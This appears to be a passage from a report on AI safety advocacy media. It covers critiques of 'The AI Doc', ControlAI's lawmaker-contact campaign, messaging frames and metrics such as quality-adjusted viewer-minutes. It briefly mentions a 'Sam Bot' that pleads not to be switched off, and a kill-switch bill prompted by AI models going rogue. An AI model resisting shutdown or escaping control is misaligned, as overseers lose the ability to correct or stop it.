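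Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, divide the interviews into roughly four groups. Roher starts with people who expect disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, advises against having more children, and Harris mentions friends working on AI risk who doubt their children will live to see high school. Lindy then tells Roher she needs him to find some hope, so he turns to enthusiasts such as the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who thinks AI will give people almost superhuman powers. A third group helps him steer between the extremes. Roher concludes that the heads of the AI companies hold the power, and interviews them last.

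He got three of the five he wanted: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined. Silverstein reports that Elon Musk also declined, but Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, says Musk agreed but never turned up.

Roher ends the film as an "apocaloptimist", someone who takes the dangers seriously but believes that people can still influence what happens.

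### What interviews with company heads gain and cost

Roher says it took a "full-court press" to get the executives. The team looked for anyone who knew a chief executive's chief of staff, or even his children's babysitter.

These interviews make a film easier to sell, and they produce statements that are surprising because they come from AI executives rather than campaigners. When Roher asks Altman to reassure him that everything will be fine, Altman answers, "That is impossible" (TechRepublic, *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity*). Amodei compares AI to a train that nobody can stop and says anyone who steps in front of it will get "squished" (Liedtke, 2026, *Sam Altman turned down a documentary's requests to talk*).

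But viewers could take Amodei's remark either as a frank admission that companies have lost control of the race or as evidence that regulation is hopeless. The second reading suits the companies, including Amodei's, which is one of those setting the pace. To protect viewers from a self-serving answer, an interviewer has to challenge it, on screen or in the edit.

TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) found that Roher and Tyrell did too little of this. The executives say that people should certainly have children because the future will be wonderful, and the film gives them as much credence as the pessimists without examining how much money the executives stand to make. Filmmakers who need access have a motive to be gentle, because winning a company's trust takes months and a reputation for ambushes would make the next executive harder to get. Muldowney and Bender point to a report in *Variety*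 that the publicity teams at all three companies were impressed, which they take as a sign of how little credibility the film has. They do not allege that any company had a say in the edit. The publicists' reaction is suggestive, though they might also have been relieved by a film that was simply fair.

Adam Bhala Lough made another documentary about AI, *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, without access to its subject. Lough spent months asking Altman for an interview and heard nothing, so Lough hired an engineer in India to build a "Sam Bot", which talks like Altman and at one point pleads with Lough not to switch it off. Lough owed Altman no courtesy and could mock him freely, but nothing the bot says is evidence of what Altman thinks.

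### Muldowney and Bender's criticism

Bender is a linguist and a well-known critic of claims about AI. She and the journalist Decca Muldowney write the newsletter of the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. Bender agreed to be interviewed for Roher's film because she thought he wanted to make sense of the debate so that he could better inform his audience. She says this is not what happened. At the screening she attended, a Sundance festival representative praised the film's "informational integrity", a description she and Muldowney thought was very far from the truth.

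Much of Muldowney and Bender's criticism concerns Roher's reporting. They say that he seems to have taken most of his experts from *TIME* magazine's 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI, and that he accepts what each group tells him without checking it. He doesn't challenge a speaker who says that AI can generate images and video "from scratch". Muldowney and Bender reply that these systems work only because companies built them from enormous collections of existing pictures and footage, much of it stolen. Roher also doesn't challenge a speaker who argues that because language models learn patterns, such as full stops at the ends of sentences, AI can uncover the patterns of the whole universe.

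They also think the story is misleading. Roher presents the third group as new people he consulted after hearing both extremes, but many of the clips come from interviews that viewers have already seen. The journey from despair to hope to balance was therefore at least partly made in the editing room. (Documentary editors rearrange material all the time, but here the order of Roher's encounters is the plot.)

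Their broadest objection is that pessimists and enthusiasts promote the same hype. Both groups treat AI as enormously powerful, so on this view a film that alternates between them leaves out people who doubt that it is. Muldowney and Bender say the film groups very different products under the name "AI" and then confuses them with imaginary technology that both groups expect to arrive with enough computing power and data. In their view, the film uses the baby to play on viewers' emotions and create urgency.

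The complaints about fact-checking and reused clips are specific, and they matter whether or not AI could cause human extinction. The complaint about imaginary technology depends on the prediction that the systems both camps expect will not arrive. Roher did include some sceptics. Bender argues on screen that the usual way of talking about AI can "exclude and dehumanize" people it already affects. But Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who links the industry to "techno-fascism", appears only briefly, and the film never fully develops her view, according to Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future*.

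Muldowney and Bender prefer *Ghost in the Machine*, which premiered at the same festival and also features Bender. Its director, Valerie Veatch, began the film after OpenAI invited her and other artists to try its video generator, Sora. She was horrified by the racist and sexist output, and by OpenAI's lack of interest when the problem came up. Roher had a similar starting point, when an image generator both impressed and frightened him. But he turned to his worries about his own child, while Veatch followed footnotes, searched archives and interviewed three dozen experts from many fields.

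Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* traces the ideas behind AI back through the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name, to the eugenicists who helped found modern statistics. It also covers the industry's environmental damage and the conditions of the workers it relies on. One reviewer called the film already out of date. Muldowney and Bender answer that the history still matters when companies change their marketing. That is fair, but a film about origins can't tell viewers much about what the newest systems do. Muldowney and Bender are not neutral judges of the two films, since they share the views in Veatch's. Engadget, which has no such stake, also thought *Ghost in the Machine* went deeper into the forces behind AI. In March 2026, Engadget reported plans for a summer cinema release and an autumn broadcast on PBS, the American public television network.

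### Why the filmmakers included opposed views

Wang says people kept asking the team whether AI was good or bad, a question he considers flawed because AI is both. He sees the problem as the race to release it as fast as possible. Kwan adds that a film about what AI could do would have been out of date by the time it was released, so the team set out to explain the economic, political and ideological pressures on the people building AI. An executive's beliefs are therefore part of the subject, even if they are wrong.

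Kwan also hoped that interviewing people "from the critics to the CEOs" would show where they agree. He admires Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, who built online platforms that use algorithms to find points of agreement between opponents. Such agreement can make a demand more persuasive. But if most of the interviewees believe that AI will soon be immensely powerful, a search for agreement will make that belief look more settled than it is, which is roughly what Bender objects to.

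Wang responds to worries about rigour by saying that Roher served as the film's "BS meter", stopping experts to ask exactly what they meant. This probably made the film easier to follow, but it doesn't address the complaint about fact-checking, because a speaker can explain a false claim clearly.

Silverstein, writing for the Sundance festival, says that the filmmakers, Roher and Tyrell, don't referee the contradictions between their experts but clearly present AI as the biggest danger of the moment. Kwan says the film does not tell people what to do, only how to think about the subject. The campaign around it is more direct. Keeping the two separate lets critics and chief executives appear in the same film without endorsing a programme, and the Center for Humane Technology can then ask the audience for specific laws. Viewers can easily miss that three of the film's experts, Harris, Raskin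 and Randima Fernando, founded the Center.

### Cinemas, streaming and reviews

*The AI Doc* premiered at Sundance in January 2026, and Focus Features opened it in 786 American cinemas on 27 March. It earned $646,020 in its first weekend and 61% less in its second, according to The Numbers, a website that tracks box office. It left cinemas after two weeks, having earned $1,271,825.

At about $12 a ticket, that is little more than 100,000 admissions, fewer than the views the *AI 2027* film drew in its first three days on YouTube. The opening weekend averaged around 70 people per cinema. Cinema audiences stay longer, but even if everyone stayed for all 104 minutes, their viewing time would total about 180,000 hours, roughly an eighth of the YouTube film's.

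Reviewers mostly liked the film, and Rotten Tomatoes rated 86% of 57 reviews favourable. Tallerico, writing for RogerEbert.com, praised Roher for trying to start a conversation rather than settle it, but wanted harder questions about class and wealth. Some experts in the film compare AI to fire, and Tallerico noted that the 1% never controlled fire. Engadget's reviewer thought the film would teach little to people who follow technology, but might help occasional ChatGPT users who don't know why it is controversial. TheWrap's reviewer found the conclusion generic and unproductive. Liedtke, writing for the Associated Press, doubted that the film would turn many viewers into apocaloptimists.

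Universal released the film for home viewing on 14 April, and it later streamed on Peacock, an American service. In September it became available to a potentially far larger audience. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it conveniently, but gave no figure for how many had watched. Netflix has been publishing viewing hours for much of its catalogue twice a year, so a figure for the autumn may appear in 2027.

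The move to Netflix also gave the film a second round of publicity. In October, Roher and Harris discussed it on the news programme *Democracy Now!* (2026), which noted that AI-driven hacks and other incidents since the film's release had further alarmed people who study the subject. Roher said he was "really scared" and was struggling to stop thinking about what he had learned.

### The discussion guide, the screenings and the Human Movement

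In *"The AI Doc" Opens Friday*, its post for the film's release, the Center for Humane Technology called "clarity" only the first step and asked viewers to join the Human Movement, its name for a public campaign for a different path on AI. The Center also offered a discussion guide for talking to friends and family. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews films for parents, recommends the film's official educator's guide to families.

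The Center for Humane Technology's web page for the film offers viewers two main next steps. They can read its AI Roadmap, which proposes laws, design standards and social norms, or sign up to the Human Movement. Both are based on the same seven principles. Some of these principles, such as protecting meaningful work and forbidding AI designed to mimic humans, would appeal to people who have never worried about extinction. The page lists 17 allied organisations, including the Center for AI Safety, the children's group Fairplay, an association of engaged Buddhists and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank.

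The Center uses the name "Human Movement" loosely enough to include successes that its campaign did not cause. The week *The AI Doc* was released, juries in California and New Mexico found against Meta and Google over addictive design and failures to protect children. The release post described these verdicts as part of the movement. Raskin had testified in one of the trials, so the Center had a connection to them, but the film contributed nothing to the lawsuits.

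The campaign comes closest to Whiteman's model in its screenings. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, booked a cinema in Washington for its opening-night *Screening of THE AI DOC*. The group's policy director spoke in the discussion afterwards, along with Joe Allen of Humans First and Sneha Revanur, the founder of the youth group Encode. Revanur also appears in the film, so one of its participants was helping to put it to use on the day it came out. Emerson College's *Invitation* describes a free preview, in which Wang took part, at the college where his co-producer Kwan had studied. The filmmakers also showed the film to high school pupils in Salt Lake City. One pupil who used ChatGPT heavily told them the film had made him question how he used the chatbot.

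Some screenings were for people who hardly needed persuading. LISA's *Screening 'The AI Doc'*, an event at an AI safety workspace, had 25 people signed up and billed the film as the one "everyone in AI Safety has been talking about". Others reached beyond the movement, such as the Thames Region Ecological Association's *Screening of The AI Doc at Grosvenor Lodge* (2026), to which the environmental group invited the public in London, Ontario, in August. A screening like that might do more to widen a coalition than a larger one for AI researchers.

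Hosts can also organise discussions that challenge the film. In May, Dartmouth College showed *The AI Doc* to a well-attended hall, followed by a panel of five academics. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026) reports that the panel welcomed the film's diverse voices but thought it amplified the hype and anxiety that bring AI companies investment and contracts, a criticism close to Muldowney and Bender's. The philosopher Susan Brison asked about the inequality that the AI race is making worse. Stoney and Helfand had counted on a union host to turn the discussion towards labour, and Dartmouth's panel similarly turned it towards criticism of the film's own framing.

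By September, the Center was asking supporters to share the film with five people and host screenings. Neither its campaign page nor its Netflix announcement reports how many screenings have been held, or how many people have joined the Human Movement or used the guide. The scattered event listings show that different kinds of groups used the film, but not how common this was or whether anyone acted afterwards. The Wisconsin mining campaigners, by contrast, knew that they had reached 1,100 people.

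## From audience to coalition: requests to viewers and shared messages

Someone who watches *The AI Doc* and worries about it for an evening is part of the film's audience. A coalition is a set of groups with different aims that act together on a shared demand, and most viewers never become part of one. Getting there takes roughly five steps. Viewers hear about the danger, then agree that it is real and that somebody should act. Some then take a small first action, such as emailing a legislator. A few join a group, which can ask them for more. Finally, their group and others agree on a shared demand.

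Advocates lose people at every step, and a huge audience doesn't guarantee that many will get through. NPR's *Campaigns are embracing influencers, but internet stardom doesn't always win votes* gives two examples from California. Tom Steyer, a progressive billionaire running for governor, spent tens of thousands of dollars on partnerships with political influencers and failed to reach the general election. Spencer Pratt, a Republican running for mayor of Los Angeles, went viral repeatedly and appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast, which averages nearly 12 million listeners a month. He lost too. (Either man might have done worse without the attention.)

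People don't always take the steps in order, either. The sociologist Ziad Munson interviewed American anti-abortion activists for a 2008 book and found that many had gone to their first meeting or protest because someone they knew invited them, and only later formed firm views. If AI safety activism is similar, a film screening among friends could recruit people whom the film has not yet convinced.

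### A video devoted to one request

The animation channel *Siliconversations* released *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You* on 30 May 2025. The whole video was a call to action, in which its maker repeatedly asked viewers to email their elected representatives using an online tool built by ControlAI. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) reports that it led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views.

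Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos, compares this video with a film that Rational Animations made with ControlAI. The film had 1.4 million views, about 18 times as many, but Trazzi believes, from talking to people at both organisations, that it produced far fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would have equalled only 0.14% of its views. Trazzi attributes the difference to the request. Most videos discuss AI risk in general and leave a link underneath, whereas the less-viewed video was about sending the email.

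That is plausible, but the comparison can't show it. Trazzi has no count of emails for the Rational Animations film, and the two videos differed in channel, style and audience as well as in the request. Someone who clicks on a title offering a trick to stop AI from killing them may already be looking for something to do, while many people watch Rational Animations for the cartoons. Viewers outside the countries the tool covered had nobody to write to, and the two channels may have had different shares of these viewers. The share of viewers who act also probably falls as a platform spreads a video beyond the people most interested in its subject, just as click-through rates do, which would give the smaller video an advantage.

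The number of emails also overstates the number of people who sent them. An American has two senators and a representative, so one visit to a tool for contacting lawmakers can easily produce three messages. By early 2026, ControlAI had counted over 160,000 messages from just over 30,000 people, an average of more than five each. At that rate, the 2,000 emails would have come from fewer than 400 people, or about 0.5% of views.

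For a campaign that only wants emails, though, the total matters more than the rate, and if Trazzi's contacts are right, the smaller video also led to more emails in total. A creator could test the explanation fairly cheaply by making several videos on similar subjects, putting a prominent request in a random half of them, and using a separate link in each video to count the people who act.

### ControlAI's contact tool and its creators

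ControlAI has built its public campaign around asking people to contact their representatives. On its *How You Can Help* page, visitors select their location, choose between an email, a letter and a phone call, and then contact their representatives. The whole process should take one to three minutes. People who want to do more can sign up to MicroCommit, which offers small tasks for anyone with five minutes a week to spare.

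Creators bring people to the tool. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) counts 14 videos published between December 2024 and January 2026, made with creators who had more than 20 million subscribers between them. ControlAI also has a mailing list of over 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, according to *How Effective Is ControlAI's Parliamentary Outreach*, which discloses a conflict of interest. The British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails. ControlAI's headline totals combine people who came from videos with people who came from the list. Trazzi suggested in 2025 that ControlAI publish how much traffic each collaboration had brought. Other groups could learn far more about which creators to work with from those figures than from the totals.

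The totals have kept growing, and ControlAI now reports over 195,000 messages. By August 2026, its page *Superintelligent AI* listed more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters of its campaign, and reported that ControlAI had briefed over 400 lawmakers in four countries. The page attributes the British lawmakers' support partly to the thousands of messages they had received "from people like you".

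That may be true, but ControlAI's staff were also meeting lawmakers in person, and about half of the British lawmakers they briefed later supported the campaign. The meetings could account for most of the support, though the messages might have helped by making lawmakers more willing to meet. Legislators' staff usually give more weight to a letter a constituent wrote personally than to a template, so a tool that makes writing quick may also reduce the weight each message carries.

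ControlAI wants to do the same thing on a much larger scale. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that $50 million a year would give the organisation a real chance of winning an international ban on superintelligence (ASI) within a few years. A commenter on the version posted to the forum *LessWrong*, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, complained that the only support for the 10% figure was a footnote saying the probabilities came "mostly" from gut feeling.

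People who send one email have not committed to sending another. For those who want to stay involved, ControlAI has started local Citizens Chapters, where members meet others nearby who share their concerns. Some creators in the Frame Fellowship also tried to turn viewers into members. According to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, fellows organised protests and started communities that gained over 100 sign-ups in their first week. This is a small number compared with the fellows' 7 million views, but a hundred people who turn up regularly may help a campaign more than several thousand who clicked a button once.

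### Trazzi's funnel and his formula

Trazzi made the comparison because he disagreed with how Abramovitch and Chen had ranked AI safety creators. Their measure, the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, multiplies watching time by scores for the audience, the message and how well the video conveys it. Trazzi liked the three scores but thought watching time was the wrong thing to multiply if donors want people to act. He proposed this instead:

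Quality-adjusted views = views × audience quality × fidelity of message × alignment of message × successful calls to action per view

Views multiplied by successful actions per view equals the number of successful actions, so the formula counts actions and adjusts for quality. A video that asks for nothing scores zero, however many people it persuades. Unless someone adds weights, the formula also counts sending an email, which takes a minute, the same as changing careers, which can take years.

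Trazzi recognises the second problem and calls a score based on actions "a bit short-sighted", because a video may be the first step towards a career change that comes much later. So he also describes AI safety media as stages of a funnel. Short clips introduce people to the subject. Targeted videos, such as the one from *Siliconversations*, get them to act, as do some interviews. One with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy led many people to sign up for PauseAI, a campaign group. Technical podcasts mainly inform people who are already in the field. On this view, donors should compare creators who work at the same stage and fund whichever stage is limiting the others. He also suggests adding two factors to the formula, one for how neglected a kind of video is and one for originality.

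Trazzi's experience with the *AI 2027* scenario shows why he thinks in stages. He first heard its authors on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, then read the scenario, then watched Drew Spartz's video about it and later the one from 80,000 Hours. He was still learning when he cut clips from interviews with one of the authors. If other people learn this way, the video that prompts someone to write an email gets credit for the effect of several earlier ones. Trazzi suspects that people who watch AI safety videos on YouTube tend to subscribe to all the channels, so some of those who sent the 2,000 emails may well have been persuaded years earlier by Robert Miles.

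A funnel also suggests that everyone has the same goal. That suits recruitment into AI safety research, which is mostly what Trazzi has in mind, but a coalition has to include people who want different things.

### Making one cause fit different people

In 1986, the sociologist David Snow and three colleagues described how movements win such people over. A frame is the way a message defines a problem, its cause and its remedy. Frame alignment, as they called it, links a movement's frame to what potential supporters already value and believe. Drawing on studies of peace activists, neighbourhood campaigns and new religious movements, they distinguished four ways of doing this:

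- Bridging connects a movement with people who already agree with it but whom nobody has organised, for example through mailing lists.
- Amplification takes a value or belief that people already hold and makes it more vivid.
- Extension widens the movement's own programme to take in things that matter to potential supporters.
- Transformation asks people to drop their existing view of something and adopt a new one.

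ControlAI's tool bridges when it gives people who are already worried a way to say so. But for much of the public, its message that AI could kill everyone requires a transformation, because most people know AI as a chatbot that helps with homework or email. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now runs the research group Palisade, thinks speaking plainly can achieve this. He told creators in Berkeley that he strikes up conversations with strangers in bars, airports and Ubers and says, "I think we might all die." The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that they usually want to hear more, but their curiosity doesn't mean they would join a campaign.

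In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages centred on extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection to their own lives. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. However, the survey measured concern rather than mobilisation, and two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which specialises in this kind of communication. ControlAI got 30,000 people to write to lawmakers about extinction, although nobody knows how many would have written about jobs.

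Politicians who want AI regulated mostly use amplification. In a statement from his office, Senator Bernie Sanders says that humanity's future can't be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". His ally in the House, Greg Casar, complains that the most advanced AI is less regulated than the average food truck. People can object to that without knowing anything about AI alignment. On the populist right, *The AMERICA Act*, a blog post about a bill from the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, says the bill will "bring tech bros to heel". In Britain, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that a legislator arguing for a ban on superintelligence told colleagues "we need to take back control". The campaign to leave the European Union used the same words, which here present superintelligence as another outside power threatening British sovereignty.

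Sanders and the populist right largely agree that a few arrogant companies are the cause of the problem, but they differ about the remedy. Sanders and Casar want to pause the development of more powerful AI and ban systems that people can't fully control, while the blog post presents Blackburn's bill as the single federal rulebook for AI that Washington has been discussing. Shared anger at the companies brings the two sides together, but they still have to agree on what to ask for.

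Advocates reach workers and parents mainly by extending their message to concerns those groups already have. Janet Oganah talks to her TikTok audience about jobs, and labour unions have signed a declaration of AI policy priorities that the Future of Life Institute promotes. The institute's Protect What's Human advertisements appeal to parents, and the Human Movement's principles cover both groups. Religious supporters may need less persuading that people should stay above machines. Faith leaders signed the 2025 superintelligence petition, and one of the declaration's headings, "Keeping Humans In Charge", could be used in many sermons without mentioning extinction.

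Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute says AI is the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders are "fighting for the same thing". A Washington Post article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer adds that these new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. They can still work together as long as their demands overlap. The danger for the movement is that someone else may satisfy its allies separately. For example, an AI company could give parents much of what they want by making its chatbots safer for children while it continues building superintelligence.

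### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics of the movement have the opposite worry, that focusing on extinction takes attention away from people AI is already hurting. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, warned that focusing on a distant catastrophe could keep society from dealing with AI's present dangers. They are AI researchers, and one is a vice president at Google, so this objection doesn't come only from opponents of the industry.

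This criticism returned in September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for AI development to slow down. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) wrote that talk of existential risk is "highly convenient" for these executives whether or not they believe it. Lennard noted that their warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. The same month, Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) accused big technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" and of capturing the media through grants. The article also announced and promoted the center's own grants of up to $25,000 each to journalists who investigate AI's current effects.

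If this objection is right, people who hear about extinction should become less worried about present harms. Researchers can test this, at least for the general public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines saying that AI could be catastrophic, headlines about its immediate effects on society, or headlines about its benefits. Participants then said how much various risks of AI concerned them.

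The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People were much more concerned about the immediate harms, whichever headlines they read. That fits the Seismic Foundation's finding that extinction comes last among the public's worries about AI. Hoes and Gilardi were not obviously hoping to vindicate the AI safety movement. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary by a writer sympathetic to the movement, quotes Hoes describing existential risk as "sci-fi doom" and objects to the phrase, but welcomes the result.

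The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that frightening people about the future makes them forget the present. But reading a few headlines in one sitting is different from living through months of coverage. A survey respondent can also be very concerned about ten things at once, while legislative committees have limited time for hearings and newspapers have a limited number of reporters. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes claimed only that debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

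Lennard's argument is mostly about companies and the politicians who listen to them, so a survey of the public can't settle it. That would take evidence that legislators dropped or weakened a measure on, say, surveillance because discussing extinction took up their time. Lennard doesn't offer any, and opposition to data centres and classroom AI grew while talk of extinction was also spreading. Some writers on the left make both arguments together. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why ruthless private companies should have such power, whether or not AI kills everyone.

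Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, describes another way the harm can occur. She told The Washington Post that money pouring into the opposing camps has polarised the field, so policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it. She thinks this undermines policy at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Less could then be done about bias even if people cared about it as much as before.

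### Where allies part ways

Data centres are the most obvious test of whether these causes can work together. Many people with no interest in superintelligence oppose them, including residents worried about their electricity bills, and a pause in building them would presumably slow AI development. Yet ControlAI refuses to support data-centre moratoriums. It says it does not back policies that fail to deal with extinction risk, and that a ban has to stop everyone, including China. It rejects deregulation of AI on the same grounds.

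Other campaigners combine the two demands. *No More Blank Checks for AI*, an open letter that a group called Action Now started on Resistbot in October 2026, asks members of Congress to support both a moratorium on data centres and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The letter is mostly about household bills, water and entry-level jobs, and raises superintelligence near the end. It had attracted 86 signatures, too few to show that combining causes works.

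Miotti defends the narrow approach by rejecting what he calls "omnicause anti-technologism". He accepts that a coalition strong enough to ban superintelligence might include people who later attack other technologies. He would consider that a bad outcome, but better than extinction. A narrow message also makes it easier to work with conservatives who like economic growth. ControlAI still joins other groups when a proposal fits its mission. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, lists ControlAI, the Alliance for Secure AI and three others as supporters of a bill that would let the government intervene quickly when an AI system goes rogue.

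The statement that ControlAI's British supporters signed is weaker than what ControlAI wants. It says superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, but it calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" rather than a ban. A reader of *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, an essay by ControlAI's Gabriel Alfour, counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112 signatories at the time. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The mild demand helped gather signatures, but it leaves open how many signatories would vote for a ban.

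Alfour's essay also widened a dispute within the movement. He accuses the AI safety community of spending a decade finding alternatives to telling the public and policymakers honestly about extinction. His criticism includes ControlAI's early days, when it ran short campaigns on subjects such as deepfakes and talked about "many other things" besides extinction to get its funding going. Some people on *LessWrong* have in turn accused ControlAI's leaders of deceiving people by deliberately conflating extinction with other risks. Miotti calls the accusations vague, names Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, as a long-standing accuser, and asks for sources. He also lists public statements about extinction going back to 2023. These show that ControlAI was not hiding its main concern, but not whether any particular campaign used a popular worry to advance a less popular one.

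Audiences may reject a warning because they distrust the speaker. Journalists found the warnings of September 2026 newsworthy because they came largely from people inside AI companies, but this made some listeners in Washington suspicious. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reports that some Republicans in Congress dismissed the warnings as a money grab. They seemed to trust the technology but distrust the biggest companies that make it, so the warnings made them wonder what those companies stood to gain. Lennard, writing from the left, had the same suspicion.

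## Measuring reach and what it costs

A donor choosing between a podcast, a film and a TikTok account has to compare audience figures that measure different things. A TikTok view can last less than a second, and a podcast episode may be downloaded but never played. In 2025, Abramovitch and Chen tried to compare such channels using a common measure. Creators disputed many of their figures, and much of what outsiders know about the cost of AI safety media comes from that dispute.

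### What the numbers count

YouTube does not publish its full rule for counting a view. People in the business generally assume that someone has to watch a long video for about 30 seconds for it to count. Since March 2025, YouTube has counted a view of a short clip each time it starts or repeats, and TikTok does much the same. These clips play automatically, so a view may only mean that somebody was scrolling past. Michaël Trazzi's most watched TikTok had 1.4 million views, but only about 217,000 of them lasted to the end.

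Netflix counts views more strictly. It divides a film's total hours watched by its length, so two people who each watch half count as one view. By that method, the *AI 2027* film's 8.9 million views would be about 2.6 million, because viewers watched 29% of it on average.

View counts can also overstate how many people a channel reaches, since a channel with 10,000 views per video may have the same 10,000 fans watching each time. Michael Dickens, commenting on Abramovitch and Chen's work, suggested a rough correction. If a video on such a channel suddenly gets 100,000 views, an evaluator could treat the extra 90,000 as new people and discount the rest.

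Channels can also buy views by paying YouTube to show their videos as advertisements. Trazzi looks for this by comparing likes with views. He would suspect a podcast episode with 20,000 views and 50 likes, a rate of 0.25%, because he thinks an unpromoted video would get 20 to 40 times as many likes, a rate of 5% to 10%. His estimate seems a little high, since the rate for the *AI 2027* film was 4%, but 0.25% is low by either standard.

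Podcast downloads can overstate how many people listen. Under the industry's usual standard, a download counts once an app has fetched about a minute of audio, whether or not anyone plays it. Apps that fetch new episodes automatically can keep adding downloads for people who have lost interest. When Apple cut back on automatic downloads in 2023, figures fell at many shows that had presumably lost no listeners. YouTube figures understate a podcast's audience because they leave out everyone who listens in a podcast app. Nathan Labenz told Abramovitch that *The Cognitive Revolution* gets more engagement from audio than from YouTube, so a ranking based on YouTube alone undervalues it.

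Watch hours are more informative than views because they reflect how long people watched. But 60 people who watch for a minute each add the same amount of watch time as one person who watches for an hour, and YouTube's autoplay can add hours after a viewer has fallen asleep.

A cinema ticket is better evidence of interest than any of these, since somebody usually paid for it and travelled to see the film. But American distributors report revenue rather than admissions, so admission figures are estimates based on an average ticket price. Supporters can also buy blocks of seats that stay empty, and enthusiasts may go twice.

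### The quality-adjusted viewer-minute

Abramovitch and Chen wanted to do for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that publishes its estimates of what donations achieve, including the spreadsheets. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), they gave this formula for the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, or QAVM:

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

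Dividing by cost gives QAVM per dollar. The first three terms multiply to the minutes people spent watching, and the evaluator chooses the other three:

- **Audience quality** is 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world. Someone with more influence, money or talent scores higher. Most audiences should score between 1 and 10, and nearly all between 0.1 and 100, but an audience consisting only of the American president might score a billion.
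- **Fidelity** covers both how important the intended message is and how well viewers receive it. An average minute of Robert Miles's videos scores 1. An evaluator who would give up ten minutes of another video for one of those minutes should score the other video 0.1. Relevant videos normally score between 0.01 and 10.
- **Alignment** is how far the evaluator agrees with the message, from −1 to 1. Someone who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and likes the message "pause AI" half as much, would give a video about pausing 0.5. A video calling for the fastest possible AI development would get −1.

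Some readers objected to the reference points. Chen thought a random human might be too low a baseline for the audience and suggested a random American or a random viewer of online video. A reader of the version in Manifund's newsletter wanted to replace Miles with Anthropic's own videos, arguing that Miles is near the top of the range. Neither change would alter the ranking, because each would multiply every channel's score by the same number. The changes would matter only when comparing channels with something outside the list, such as the price of an advertisement.

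Costs include unpaid work. Abramovitch asked creators what their time would earn elsewhere, because otherwise a creator could improve their score by not drawing a salary. He then subtracted any income from advertisements and sponsors. That rewards channels people want to watch, but it distorts the scores of channels that nearly break even, because the formula divides by the remaining costs. *The Cognitive Revolution* had $250,000 of costs left after revenue. If sponsors had paid another $200,000, its score would have been five times as high with no extra viewers. Abramovitch admitted that a profitable podcast "somewhat breaks" the formula.

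Abramovitch and Chen concluded that good AI safety channels produce about 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. The best results came from channels with income of their own, such as Drew Spartz's *Species* and *The Cognitive Revolution*, and from well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and short clips did worse. (*The Cognitive Revolution* is itself a long podcast, so its revenue probably explains much of its high place.)

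Dickens also ranked the channels by views per dollar, without adjusting for length or quality. These are the results for seven of them, using the data as first published.

| Channel | Cost in the estimate | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | $24,000 | 217 |
| *AI in Context* | $126,000 | 36 |
| *Species* | $200,000, half of it Spartz's time | 35 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | $500,000 | 35 |
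| *The Cognitive Revolution* | $250,000 after revenue | 23 |
| Robert Miles | $1 million over ten years | 7 |
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | 5 |

Rational Animations had more views than any other channel on the list, but Abramovitch said it had also spent more than all the others combined.

### What the *AI 2027* film cost per hour

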